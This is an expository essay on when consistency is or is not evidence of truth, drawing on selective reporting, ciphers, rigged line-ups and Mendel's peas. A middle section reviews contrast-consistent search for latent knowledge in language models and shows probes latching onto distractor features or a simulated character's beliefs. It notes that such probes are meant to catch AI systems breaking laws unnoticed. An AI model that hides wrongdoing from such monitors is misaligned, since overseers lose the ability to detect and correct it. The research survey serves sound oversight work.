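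A pass can even count against an output by itself, provided that correct outputs sometimes fail. Honest witnesses forget things and contradict themselves about details. If only 60% of the correct outputs that nobody built pass, then 100 correct outputs yield 20 + 48 = 68 passes, against 82 from 100 incorrect ones. A pass then lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.45. In general, if the generator builds a correct output with probability q₁ and an incorrect one with probability q₀, a pass is evidence against the output when

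q₁ + (1 − q₁)a < q₀ + (1 − q₀)b.

This can't happen when a = 1, because the left side is then 1. Distrusting a story for being too neat makes sense only if true stories tend to be less neat.

### Choosing what to show

A generator can also produce a consistent output by making several and showing only one that passes. Suppose someone has settled on a claim and keeps rewriting the story that supports it until one passes. The first draft passes if the claim is true, but each draft has an independent one in ten chance of passing if the claim is false. With up to two drafts, a false claim has a 19% chance of passing, so the likelihood ratio is 5.3, the same as for q = 0.1. With up to eight drafts the ratio is about 1.8, as for q = 0.5, and with up to twenty it is 1.1.

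Selecting a draft for its consistency weakens that consistency as evidence when the claim stays the same from draft to draft. By contrast, a clerk who recopies a card number until it passes its checksum has a new chance of getting the number right each time, so his first passing copy is as likely to be correct as one that passed on the first attempt.

In *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives an example of a conclusion fixed before the arguments for it are written. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and certain signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds. A "clever arguer" sells his services to whichever owner bids more. He writes at the bottom of a page that this owner's box contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in its favour and none against. In Yudkowsky's view,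 the conclusion is evidence only of who paid more, whatever the arguer writes above it. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes before estimating a probability, so her conclusion depends on the signs, even though her page may contain similar words.

Yudkowsky leaves open whether the hiring is connected with where the diamond is. Owners may be keener to hire an advocate if they think a good case could be made for their box, which would make the advocate's conclusion weak evidence that the box holds the diamond. Or owners who fear that their box is empty may bid higher, which would make the conclusion evidence that it is empty, as with the generator that builds consistent output when it doesn't know the answer.

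The signs listed above the written conclusion can still be useful evidence, even though the conclusion itself is worthless. If the arguer may omit facts but not invent them, the box really does have a blue stamp. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, argues that the listener should take into account both the fact and the arguer's decision to report it. In his example, a coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Zack Davis, in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, calculates how likely the coin is to favour heads under two rules the reporter might be following. The table adds a third rule, in which he picks any three heads to report.

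| Reporter's rule | Likelihood ratio in favour of heads bias | Probability of heads bias |
|---|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, however they land | 8 | 0.89 |
| Report three heads, chosen at random, if there are that many | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| Report every head and no tails | 1/16 | 0.06 |

Each head doubles the odds of a heads bias and each tail halves them. If the reporter chose in advance which three flips to report, three heads multiply the odds by 2³ = 8. If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are multiplied by 2³/2⁷ = 1/16. If he needs only three heads to report, he will find them 99.7% of the time with a heads-biased coin and 70% of the time with a tails-biased one. With more flips, he would be almost certain to find them either way, and the ratio of those probabilities would approach 1.

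The Monty Hall problem, which Yudkowsky also discusses, has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another to reveal an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the odds of winning by switching depend on the rule. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, switching wins two times in three. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, and it happens to be empty, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses.

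### Misjudging the filter

Two recent economics papers model readers who may ignore selection. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) distinguishes a reader's "naive belief", formed as if the sender had disclosed every result, from a posterior that allows for hidden results. For the coin, the naive belief is 0.89. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a reader who weighs each displayed item carefully but doesn't consider how advocates chose it. This reader draws no conclusion from an empty space, may treat repetitions of one item as independent confirmations, and can therefore reach the wrong answer even when every calculation is correct.

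Davis gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. It will still land tails about 100 times in 10,000 flips, enough for a selective reporter to convince a trusting listener that the coin strongly favours tails. A listener who knows how the reporter chooses what to report can't be misled this way, so Davis recommends that people who filter their reports say how they do it. He also points out that one biased reporter's reports will stand out from everyone else's, but if social pressure leads a whole community to leave out the same kinds of facts, comparing reports won't reveal what is missing.

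Weak support can count against a claim when you know that somebody selected the evidence. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* treats arguments as random draws whose average strength the listener tries to estimate. If speakers present only their better draws, a poor argument suggests that the ones they held back were worse. Similarly, in the last row of the coin table, a reporter who mentions every head and reports only three has revealed that the other seven flips were tails.

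In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader suggested that a listener should lower his probability for a claim as soon as he knows he is hearing an advocate for it. Yudkowsky replied that the probability should start at 0.5, rise with each point the advocate makes, and drop sharply when he stops, because the listener doesn't know until then that there are no more points. The coin example supports this. If a reporter mentions heads in random order, the probability of a heads bias after three heads is 0.59 if he is still talking and 0.06 if he has finished. Yudkowsky agreed with another reader that weak opening arguments justify some reduction even before the advocate stops, since people usually lead with their best.

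This does not justify dismissing every argument that an interested party makes. Yudkowsky warns that someone annoyed by an opposing argument usually already knows the best arguments for his own side. He therefore has no reason to suppose that the speaker is hiding more facts that support that side, and he should give the blue stamp full weight. Correcting for what a speaker leaves out matters most for someone new to a question who has heard only one side. Courts address this by giving each side an advocate, so that someone has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky considers this almost as good as a single curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but less so when there are many.

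### Admitting only evidence that fits

Generators also select which evidence to accept. Someone who rejects evidence that conflicts with his beliefs will keep those beliefs consistent, and in some conditions this may also keep them accurate. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin simulated such agents to find out when the policy helps.

The simulated world is a Bayesian network of four propositions: that it is cloudy, that it is raining, that the sprinkler is on, and that the grass is wet. The agents know which of these influence which, but not the probabilities. Their initial estimates differ from the true values by up to a set amount. In each of 50 rounds, an agent receives a batch of observations and calculates new estimates. Ordinary agents always adopt them. A filtering agent first measures the coherence of the most probable overall state of the world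 under the new estimates. If it is lower than the coherence of the most probable state under the old estimates, the agent rejects the new evidence and keeps the old estimates.

Trpin and Justin corrupted the evidence in two ways. With random noise, each observed value had some chance of being flipped between true and false. With systematic bias, some observations came from a second network with altered probabilities, as if a sprinkler manufacturer were playing down rain's role in wetting the grass. Trpin and Justin measured an agent's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent's probabilities match the true ones and grows as they differ more. The table gives the ordinary agents' average error minus the filtering agents', so a positive number means filtering helped.

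| Corrupted evidence | Starting estimates within 0.05 | Within 0.2 | Within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 5% | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Random noise, 15% | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Random noise, 30% | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Systematic bias, 5% | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Systematic bias, 15% | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Systematic bias, 30% | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

Filtering helped at every level of initial accuracy when random noise was 20% or more. With 5% noise, it helped negligibly at best, and it hurt agents who started with poor estimates because it kept them from learning. Under systematic bias, it almost always hurt, though the losses were much smaller than the largest gains under noise. Three measures of coherence gave very similar results, and the pattern held over 500 rounds and in a network of eight propositions.

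Trpin and Justin attribute the gains to the filter's conservatism. In noisy conditions, filtering agents' estimates moved in the same direction as ordinary agents' estimates, but less far. An agent that started with accurate estimates and ignored all further evidence would also have been unaffected by the noise, so the gains are not good evidence that coherence can be used to distinguish true observations from false ones.

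The results under bias suggest that the filter sometimes admits misleading evidence and keeps out reliable evidence. This happened even though Trpin and Justin made the most probable state less coherent in the biased network than in the true one, so the biased evidence had no advantage in coherence. In one example with poor starting estimates, the ordinary agent approached the truth while the filtering agent moved away from it. The filter never lets an agent accept a fall in coherence, but an agent can meet that condition whether it is moving toward the truth or away from it.

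Trpin and Justin compare these results with two episodes in physics. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, with statistical significance well above the usual threshold for a discovery. Most physicists suspected an error because the result contradicted relativity, and their established beliefs proved accurate when investigators eventually traced the result to a faulty fibre-optic connection.

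The established value for the charge of the electron was slightly wrong because Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement relied on an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. Later experiments often gave better values, but physicists played down the differences or dismissed them as outliers, and the accepted figure took decades to reach the correct one. Results that agreed with Millikan's were weaker confirmation than they appeared, because physicists were more willing to discard results that disagreed.

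## How many wrong answers would also fit

Consistency is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when fewer wrong answers would also be consistent. A codebreaker tries keys until one turns the ciphertext into readable sentences, much as a suspect revises his alibi until it has no gaps. Nobody doubts the solution of a long cryptogram, because a page of ciphertext almost never has two readable solutions. The alibi is less convincing because the suspect could have invented countless false ones without gaps.

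### A cipher with one solution

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter stands for another letter throughout the message. The key is the list of which letter stands for which, and there are 26! = 26 × 25 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Identifying one takes about 88.4 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out how much ciphertext a codebreaker needs before only one key fits.

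The answer depends on how predictable the language is. If every string of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. English carries far less, because a *u* nearly always follows a *q*, and most strings of letters are not words at all. A common estimate is 1.5 bits a letter. On that estimate, about 2^(1.5n) of the 2^(4.7n) possible strings of n letters read as English, so a random string does so with probability 2^(−3.2n). If a wrong key turns the ciphertext into what is in effect a random string, the expected number of wrong keys that still give readable text is

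F = 2^88.4 × 2^(−3.2n) = 2^(88.4 − 3.2n).

| Letters of ciphertext | Wrong keys expected to give readable text |
|---|---|
| 10 | 95 million billion |
| 20 | 22 million |
| 25 | 340 |
| 28 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 0.000000000001 |

The number falls to one at 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. Cryptographers call this length the *unicity distance*.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. A key picked at random has prior odds of 1 to 2^88.4 of being right. The right key always gives readable text and a wrong one does so with probability 2^(−3.2n), so the likelihood ratio is 2^(3.2n) and the posterior odds are 1/F. With 20 letters, the odds are still 22 million to one against a key that gives readable text being right. With 40 letters, they are about 800 billion to one in its favor. Even a solver who wants a readable message badly enough to try every key has only a one in a trillion chance of finding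 a wrong key that gives one at 40 letters.

A solution of that length also confirms the solver's guess about the type of cipher. If the message had used another system, the chance that any substitution key would produce readable text would be the same one in a trillion.

### What the count assumes

The formula treats all keys as equally likely, all readable messages as about equally likely, and the text produced by a wrong key as random. The last assumption is the weakest. Two keys that differ only in letters missing from the message give the same text. If a 20-letter message uses 12 different letters, the solver can arrange the other 14 letters of the alphabet in 14! ways, or about 87 billion, without changing the message. So the 22 million in the table is not a count of rival messages.

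Shannon corrected for this by counting only as much of the key as a message of a given length is likely to use. He also assumed English was less predictable, so each letter removed about 2.3 bits, compared with 3.2 in the later estimate. These changes have opposite effects on the unicity distance, which he calculated as about 27 letters. He reported that this agreed with experience, since cryptograms of 30 letters nearly always had a single solution, while with 20 letters it was usually easy to find several.

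The estimate can fail badly for very short texts, as the textbook *Cryptography* also warns. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, so it has only 26 keys, and the formula implies that two letters should be enough to solve it. Shannon tried one on a passage that began in the middle of "increases", with the letters *creas*. After three letters, four messages were still fairly probable. After four, two were left, and the wrong one (*pern*, as in "supernatural") was more probable, at 0.63 to 0.37, until the fifth letter eliminated it. Much of the predictability of English comes from longer stretches of text, so four letters show little of it.

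The calculation also takes the rules of the cipher as fixed. Shannon treats doubt about the rules as an extra part of the key. If a solver may choose among 1,000 types of cipher, each with as many keys, he has 10 more bits of freedom and needs about three more letters to compensate. That is a small price, but it rises steeply if he may make a fresh choice at every letter. With c bits of choice per letter, the expected number of false solutions becomes

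F = 2^(88.4 + cn − 3.2n).

A solver who allows himself two readings of each letter has c = 1 and needs 40 letters instead of 28. If he allows himself ten readings, c is 3.3. His freedom then grows faster than the text can restrict it, so a longer text gives him more false solutions to choose from.

A solver who tries enough rules can find a message in a text that doesn't contain one. Shannon mentions the ciphers that enthusiasts claimed Francis Bacon had hidden in Shakespeare. He advised trusting a solution if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, the length at which only one solution is likely to fit, and regarding it as "highly suspicious" if the text is about as long or shorter. Applying this advice requires knowing how many rules the solver was willing to try, and the finished solution doesn't show the ones he abandoned. Fixing the rules and then applying them to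 new text avoids the problem, as happened with Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece.

If every message is acceptable, no amount of ciphertext will identify the right key. Suppose the sender enciphers a string of random letters. Every key then turns the ciphertext into a string that he might equally well have sent, so checking that the result is a possible message rules out no keys. Shannon called such systems "ideal" and pointed out that a cipher designer can approach one by removing the predictable parts of a message before enciphering it.

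### A search for truth inside a language model

Researchers have run into the same lack of constraint when trying to find out what a language model represents as true. A model may produce false text even if its internal computations contain the information needed to identify the text as false. For example, it may repeat a common misconception because it was trained to imitate what people write. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for that information directly, without using labels for which answers are right.

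The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and turns each into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and the researcher records its *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes along the way. The two texts differ most obviously in their final word. To remove that difference, the researcher subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" activations.

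The researcher then trains a *probe*, a small formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. This number is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Let p₊ be the probe's value for the "Yes" text and p₋ its value for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average, over all the questions, of the loss

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

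The first term checks that the probabilities of the two texts sum to one, as they should because exactly one of the texts is true. A probe could satisfy this by giving 0.5 to everything, which the second term penalises. Values of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, values of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, and values of 1 and 0 have none.

The argument for CCS was that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy", which in the cipher analogy means that few wrong keys should fit.

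The first results looked promising. Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets and averaged the results for five of them, because the sixth had trained on nine of the datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for bias towards one option. A probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop rather than the errors.

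Two details already pointed to a problem. The loss doesn't determine whether a high value means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. They also tried a simpler method with no consistency term, which uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. It scored 70.1%, only about one point less than CCS.

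### Every set of answers fits

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the consistency relation does not favour truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example by the right answer, by whether the question has an even number of letters, or by a coin toss. If a probe outputs p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h, the two values sum to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms of the loss vanish and the probe gets the best possible score, whichever rule it follows.

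There are 2ⁿ ways to answer n yes-or-no questions, and all of them pass the consistency check. For 40 questions, that is about a trillion sets of answers, whereas the expected number of wrong keys that fit 40 letters of ciphertext is about a trillionth. More questions don't help, because each one doubles the number of possible sets of answers and the check rules none of them out. A perfect score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two sets of answers, so it doesn't favor either one.

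Real probes never reach exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for imperfect ones. On any question where the probe's answer differs from the desired one, we can replace both p₊ and p₋ with one minus their value. A pair such as 0.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.2 and 0.7. The sum was 0.1 above one and is now 0.1 below it, so the squared error is the same. The second term also stays the same if the loss penalises distance from 1 in the same way as distance from 0, which the original version did not do. Repeating this for other questions turns any probe into one that gives any desired answers, without changing the loss.

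These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations can't express every rule. To work on new questions, it needs a feature that the model represents, and there is no reason to expect a model to represent the results of coin tosses. Which of the remaining features the probe finds depends on influences other than the loss, such as the wording of the prompt and how strongly each feature shows up in the activations. If CCS succeeds, it is mostly because truth happens to be the most prominent of these features, and only slightly because of the consistency relation.

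### What the probes found instead

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features of their own. In one experiment on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and PCA classified the reviews well on unmodified prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, on the modified ones. PCA had learned to distinguish the two added words instead, and so had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, so the feature each one found depended on those weights.

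A second experiment used opinions, which many real datasets contain, instead of random fruit. Each prompt reported that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected something simpler than an opinion, since a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word in Alice's verdict matched the word at the end of the prompt.

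A third experiment avoided that difficulty because Alice never stated a view on the passage being classified. The task was to identify the passage's topic, and examples in the prompt showed that Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on passages about companies, though they did well on the other thirteen topics. PCA mostly still gave the right answers.

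Testing for more kinds of consistency would rule out some wrong answers but might not rule out all of them. Besides the rule about negation, a test could require that if two statements are both true, their conjunction is true as well. Answers determined by a random word at the end of a prompt would fail such a test. The opinions of a coherent character would probably pass it, and Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to represent such opinions because doing so helps it predict text written by many kinds of people. The old objection to coherentism applies again, since several incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent and one model may contain all of them.

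### Counting the features that fit

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later examined why CCS succeeds where it does. They ran it on nine datasets with the model Llama-2-7b. When probes read the activations at the answer word, average accuracy ranged from 100% on simple comparisons to 54% on a test of whether one text follows from another. They then removed each term of the loss in turn, on five datasets where CCS does well. Probes trained on the second term alone were still right 81% to 100% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for probes trained on the consistency term alone. The second term favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, so it steers the probe towards prominent features.

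Schouten and Bloem also found a way to estimate how many features fit. If a feature takes opposite values for the two texts in a pair, adding the two activations cancels it. Their method gives each direction in the activations a score, called an eigenvalue, for how well it cancels relative to how much it varies. On Amazon reviews, one direction scored far higher than the rest, and CCS was reliably accurate. Where the scores were more even, the accuracy of CCS depended on its random starting weights.

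COPA, a test of common-sense cause and effect, had two leading directions. The first, which fit best, tracked whether the proposed answer was pleasant ("His guests were gracious") or unpleasant ("His guests went hungry"), so a researcher who looked only at that direction would have mistaken pleasantness for truth. The second gave the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes. The scores can show that more than one feature fits, but researchers needed examples and known answers to choose between them.

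*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) presents a method meant to remove the competing features. It sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average from the activations in that cluster, so that a feature such as "Banana" or "Shed" no longer stands out. This improves accuracy in various settings, but the method still relies on truth being the most prominent feature left.

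*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) adds a different constraint. Its method searches for labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from one another. Random labels would fail the second requirement, so this requirement does eliminate wrong answers, and the method works well on several standard tasks. To show its limits, the researchers built a dataset that counted any poem mentioning the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with how the model judges poems. People can fail in the same way. On a task at which models far outperform humans, five annotators gave labels that never contradicted one another but were right only 60% of the time.

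*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) reports a broader test of CCS, PCA and several prompting methods, mostly on Llama 3.1 models. One dataset contained fact-checked statements by politicians and others, each also labelled by political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. The only exceptions combined many PCA probes. On arithmetic problems, saying that someone agreed with one of two solutions lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 percentage points, whereas extra punctuation lowered them by less than 5. This fits the view that the damage depends on how prominent the competing feature is.

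Canavan and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. Every "Yes" text is then true, so subtracting the average of the "Yes" activations removes information about truth along with information about the word. Surprisingly, they did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as about arithmetic. No method was reliable across all the tests, though the researchers did not try every kind of method, and they concede that some of their datasets were artificial.

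CCS is still used for comparison. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false output from language models, includes it but uses labelled examples to decide which end of the probe's scale means "false". That choice requires only one bit of information, but the consistency relation can't provide it.

If only a few features fit, a little more outside information could do much to identify the right one. Collin Burns has suggested that truth-like features will be few enough to list and compare. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since models represent many things, including the beliefs of different political groups and cultures. But even with a thousand candidates, ten questions with known answers would isolate one if each question halved the remaining candidates.

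It is hard to find questions that distinguish a feature that tracks truth from one that tracks what well-informed people believe. People can supply answers only where they know them, and on those questions the two features always agree. They differ only where people are mistaken or ignorant, which is where a method like CCS would be most useful. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that humans wouldn't notice. There would be no known cases to test the probe on, so if it tracked the wrong feature, people might not notice until it failed catastrophically.

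## Sources that make the same mistakes

When there are many possible wrong answers, sources that err independently seldom agree on one. Agreement on a wrong answer becomes much more likely when a single cause, called a *shared fault*, pushes all the sources towards it, as when every witness has seen the same misleading photograph. Even a rare shared fault can matter a great deal, because it can make a hundred sources agree as easily as two.

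### A rigged line-up

In the model of the ten suspects, witnesses who are right half the time and independently name Forbes raise the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, then 0.9, then 0.99. Suppose now that the police already suspect Forbes, and that in one line-up in a hundred an officer tips off the witnesses. In these rigged line-ups every witness names Forbes, guilty or not. In a fair line-up each witness names him with probability 1/2 if he is guilty and 1/18 if he is innocent. For n witnesses,

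P(all name Forbes | guilty) = 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/2)ⁿ

P(all name Forbes | innocent) = 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/18)ⁿ.

The table covers 100,000 such line-ups. Forbes is guilty in 10,000 of them, and an officer has rigged 1,000. Each count is the expected number of line-ups in which all the witnesses name Forbes.

| Witnesses | Fair, Forbes guilty | Fair, Forbes innocent | Rigged, Forbes guilty | Rigged, Forbes innocent | Probability of guilt |
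|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,950 | 4,950 | 100 | 900 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2,475 | 275 | 100 | 900 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1,238 | 15 | 100 | 900 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 309 | under 1 | 100 | 900 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 10 | under 1 | 100 | 900 | 0.11 |

With one witness, the main danger is an ordinary mistake. Requiring a second witness to agree removes nearly all of these mistakes, because two mistaken witnesses rarely name the same man, but only half of the correct identifications, so the probability of guilt rises. Most of the remaining false agreements come from rigged line-ups, and further witnesses can't remove those. Each new witness in a fair line-up still has an even chance of missing a guilty Forbes, so the number of correct agreements keeps shrinking while the false ones stay at about 900, and the probability of guilt falls. After ten identifications, it is 99% certain that the line-up was rigged. An identification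 in a rigged line-up is no evidence about Forbes's guilt, so the probability that he is guilty is almost back to 0.1.

These figures also follow from the formula for output that was built to pass, with q = 0.01. The likelihood ratio eventually falls because honest witnesses often fail to agree even when the suspect is guilty. If they always recognised the culprit, one identification would put the probability of guilt at 0.92, and further identifications would not change it.

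A dissenting witness can therefore strengthen the case against Forbes. If a rigged line-up always makes every witness name him, then nine witnesses naming him and one naming somebody else means that the line-up wasn't rigged and he is almost certainly guilty. If each witness in a rigged line-up instead names Forbes only nine times in ten, the probability of guilt is 0.12 when all ten name him, 0.28 when nine do and 0.72 when eight do.

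### Pots, judges and prime numbers

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked through several cases with this structure in *Too good to be true*. In the simplest, an archaeologist in Britain digs up a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. British clay contains a certain trace element, but the laboratory test for it is wrong 30% of the time, so the archaeologist repeats the test. However, 1% of pots come from makers in either country who added large amounts of the element, and these pots test positive 90% of the time. The probability that the pot is British reaches 0.95 after five positive results in a row, but falls to 0.62 after twenty and 0.51 after thirty, because an ordinary British pot would almost certainly have produced some negative results by then.

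The decline need not end at 0.5. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, the probability would settle at 0.8. If the test could still tell contaminated British pots from contaminated Italian ones, but less reliably, the probability would fall at first and then climb towards 1 as results accumulated.

For police line-ups, Gunn and colleagues took error rates from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. When the culprit was present, witnesses failed to pick him out 48% of the time. When he was absent, 80% picked someone, so an innocent suspect in a line-up of six has a 13% chance of being picked. If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as not, and 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick him, the probability of guilt peaks at 0.94 after three unanimous identifications and falls as more witnesses agree. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the peak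 comes after five identifications, and ten are still weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Gunn and colleagues also defend a rule in the Talmud under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges found guilty. Most capital cases had 23 judges. With error rates from research on juries and a 1% chance of biased proceedings, the probability of guilt is 0.99 if 20 judges vote to convict, but 0.59 if all 23 do. The calculation treats the judges' votes as independent, although judges confer. The Talmud also gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

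Their last example is a test for prime numbers, which many encryption systems need. A prime passes every round of the Rabin–Miller test, while a composite number passes each round with probability at most 1/4. After 64 rounds, the probability of accepting a composite number is at most 4⁻⁶⁴, or 2⁻¹²⁸, if the computer works properly. In a simpler primality test that used trial division, the instructions for returning "prime" and "composite" differed by a single bit, so one memory error could make the program accept every odd number.

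From Google's data on memory failures, Gunn and colleagues estimated that a given bit has a 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ chance of flipping in a month. If one such flip can disable the test, the risk of accepting a composite number is over 2⁸⁰ (about a trillion trillion) times the theoretical risk. About 21 of the 64 rounds bring the theoretical risk down to the level of the hardware risk, so the other 43 add almost nothing. Those extra rounds don't count against a prime, because a prime passes every round. Error-correcting memory or repeating the test on a second computer would help far more than extra rounds.

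### Objections to the line-up model

The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Too good to be true*. He found the mathematics interesting but did not believe that adding more witnesses who agree would make an identification no better than a guess. He noted that the paper contains no data on police line-ups, and he suspected that its conclusion depended heavily on an assumption of independence.

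The objection to the numbers is fair. The witnesses' error rates come from an experiment, but the 1% rate of biased line-ups and their 90% effect on witnesses are assumptions, and these assumptions determine where the probability peaks. In the model, a line-up is also either entirely fair to every witness or heavily biased for every witness. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and not for others, and that real biases vary in degree.

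A reader commenting on Gelman's post added that a shared fault doesn't require misconduct. If one person in the line-up has a conspicuous feature, honest witnesses may all pick him for that reason, so shared faults are more common than rigging. If the culprit had red hair and Forbes is the only red-haired man in the line-up, the police may have learned only that the culprit had red hair, even if a hundred witnesses name Forbes. The probability of his guilt then settles at its value for a red-haired suspect, which may be well above where it began. Something similar happens with the pots when 80% of the contaminated ones are British.

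### Mendel's peas

The statistician Ronald Fisher judged the results of Gregor Mendel's pea experiments too consistent. Mendel's theory of inheritance, published in 1866, predicts that when certain hybrid plants fertilise themselves, three-quarters of their offspring will show one form of a trait and one-quarter the other. From one set of hybrids, Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, where the theory predicts 5,493 and 1,831. A difference of 19 is unremarkable in so large a sample, but Fisher noticed that nearly all of Mendel's results were about this close or closer.

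In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), Fisher used the chi-squared statistic to measure how far Mendel's counts departed from prediction. For genuine data, chi-squared averages one for each independent comparison. The experiments that Fisher assigned to one year had 24 such comparisons, so the expected total was 24, but the actual total was 6.6. He calculated that a total this low would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 trials. For all of Mendel's experiments together, he put the probability of so close a fit at 7 in 100,000.

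Fisher also found that some of the data agreed with a prediction that was slightly wrong. Mendel's theory predicts that, among plants with the dominant form of a trait, there are two hybrids for each pure-bred plant. To tell them apart, he grew ten offspring from each plant and classed it as a hybrid if any of them showed the other form. But a hybrid has a 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, chance of producing ten offspring that all show the dominant form, and Mendel would have classed such a plant as pure-bred. Among 600 plants, he should have counted about 377 hybrids and 223 pure-bred plants. He reported 399 and 201, almost exactly the 400 and 200 he would have expected if he had overlooked the problem.

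The same thing happened in a later experiment with 473 plants. Fisher calculated that chance would produce a total deviation this large in the direction of Mendel's prediction only once in 444 trials. Although honest counts would also come close to a correct prediction, counts that come close to a mistaken one suggest that the expectation influenced them.

As an undergraduate in 1911, Fisher suggested that Mendel might have "unconsciously placed doubtful plants on the side which favoured his hypothesis". By 1936, he thought that this could explain some of the seed counts, since seeds may be discoloured or misshapen, but not the tests that classified whole plants. He suggested instead that an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" might have deceived Mendel. Such an assistant would be a shared source of error, because his knowledge of the theory would bias every count towards it.

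Fisher considered more innocent explanations for the hybrid counts. If Mendel had grown about fifteen offspring from each plant in the later experiment, most of that experiment's discrepancy would disappear. But Mendel described sowing ten seeds per plant in the earlier experiments, and Fisher doubted that he had room for many more in the later one. Mendel might also have preferred to test larger plants, which may more often have been hybrids, but in the later experiment he tested every plant he grew.

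In the continuing dispute over Mendel's results, later defenders have pointed out that he left out some small batches of offspring whose ratios, by his own account, departed noticeably from the prediction. Leaving these out would make the remaining results fit better even if no one falsified a count. Some also argue that Fisher misjudged how much chance variation to expect, because Mendel mostly counted visible traits rather than the underlying hereditary types.

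Fisher's figure of 7 in 100,000 is the probability of such a close fit if the counts were honest and complete, not the probability that they were honest and complete. The figure also doesn't count against Mendel's theory. The close fit may be poor evidence for the theory, but later breeding experiments confirmed it.

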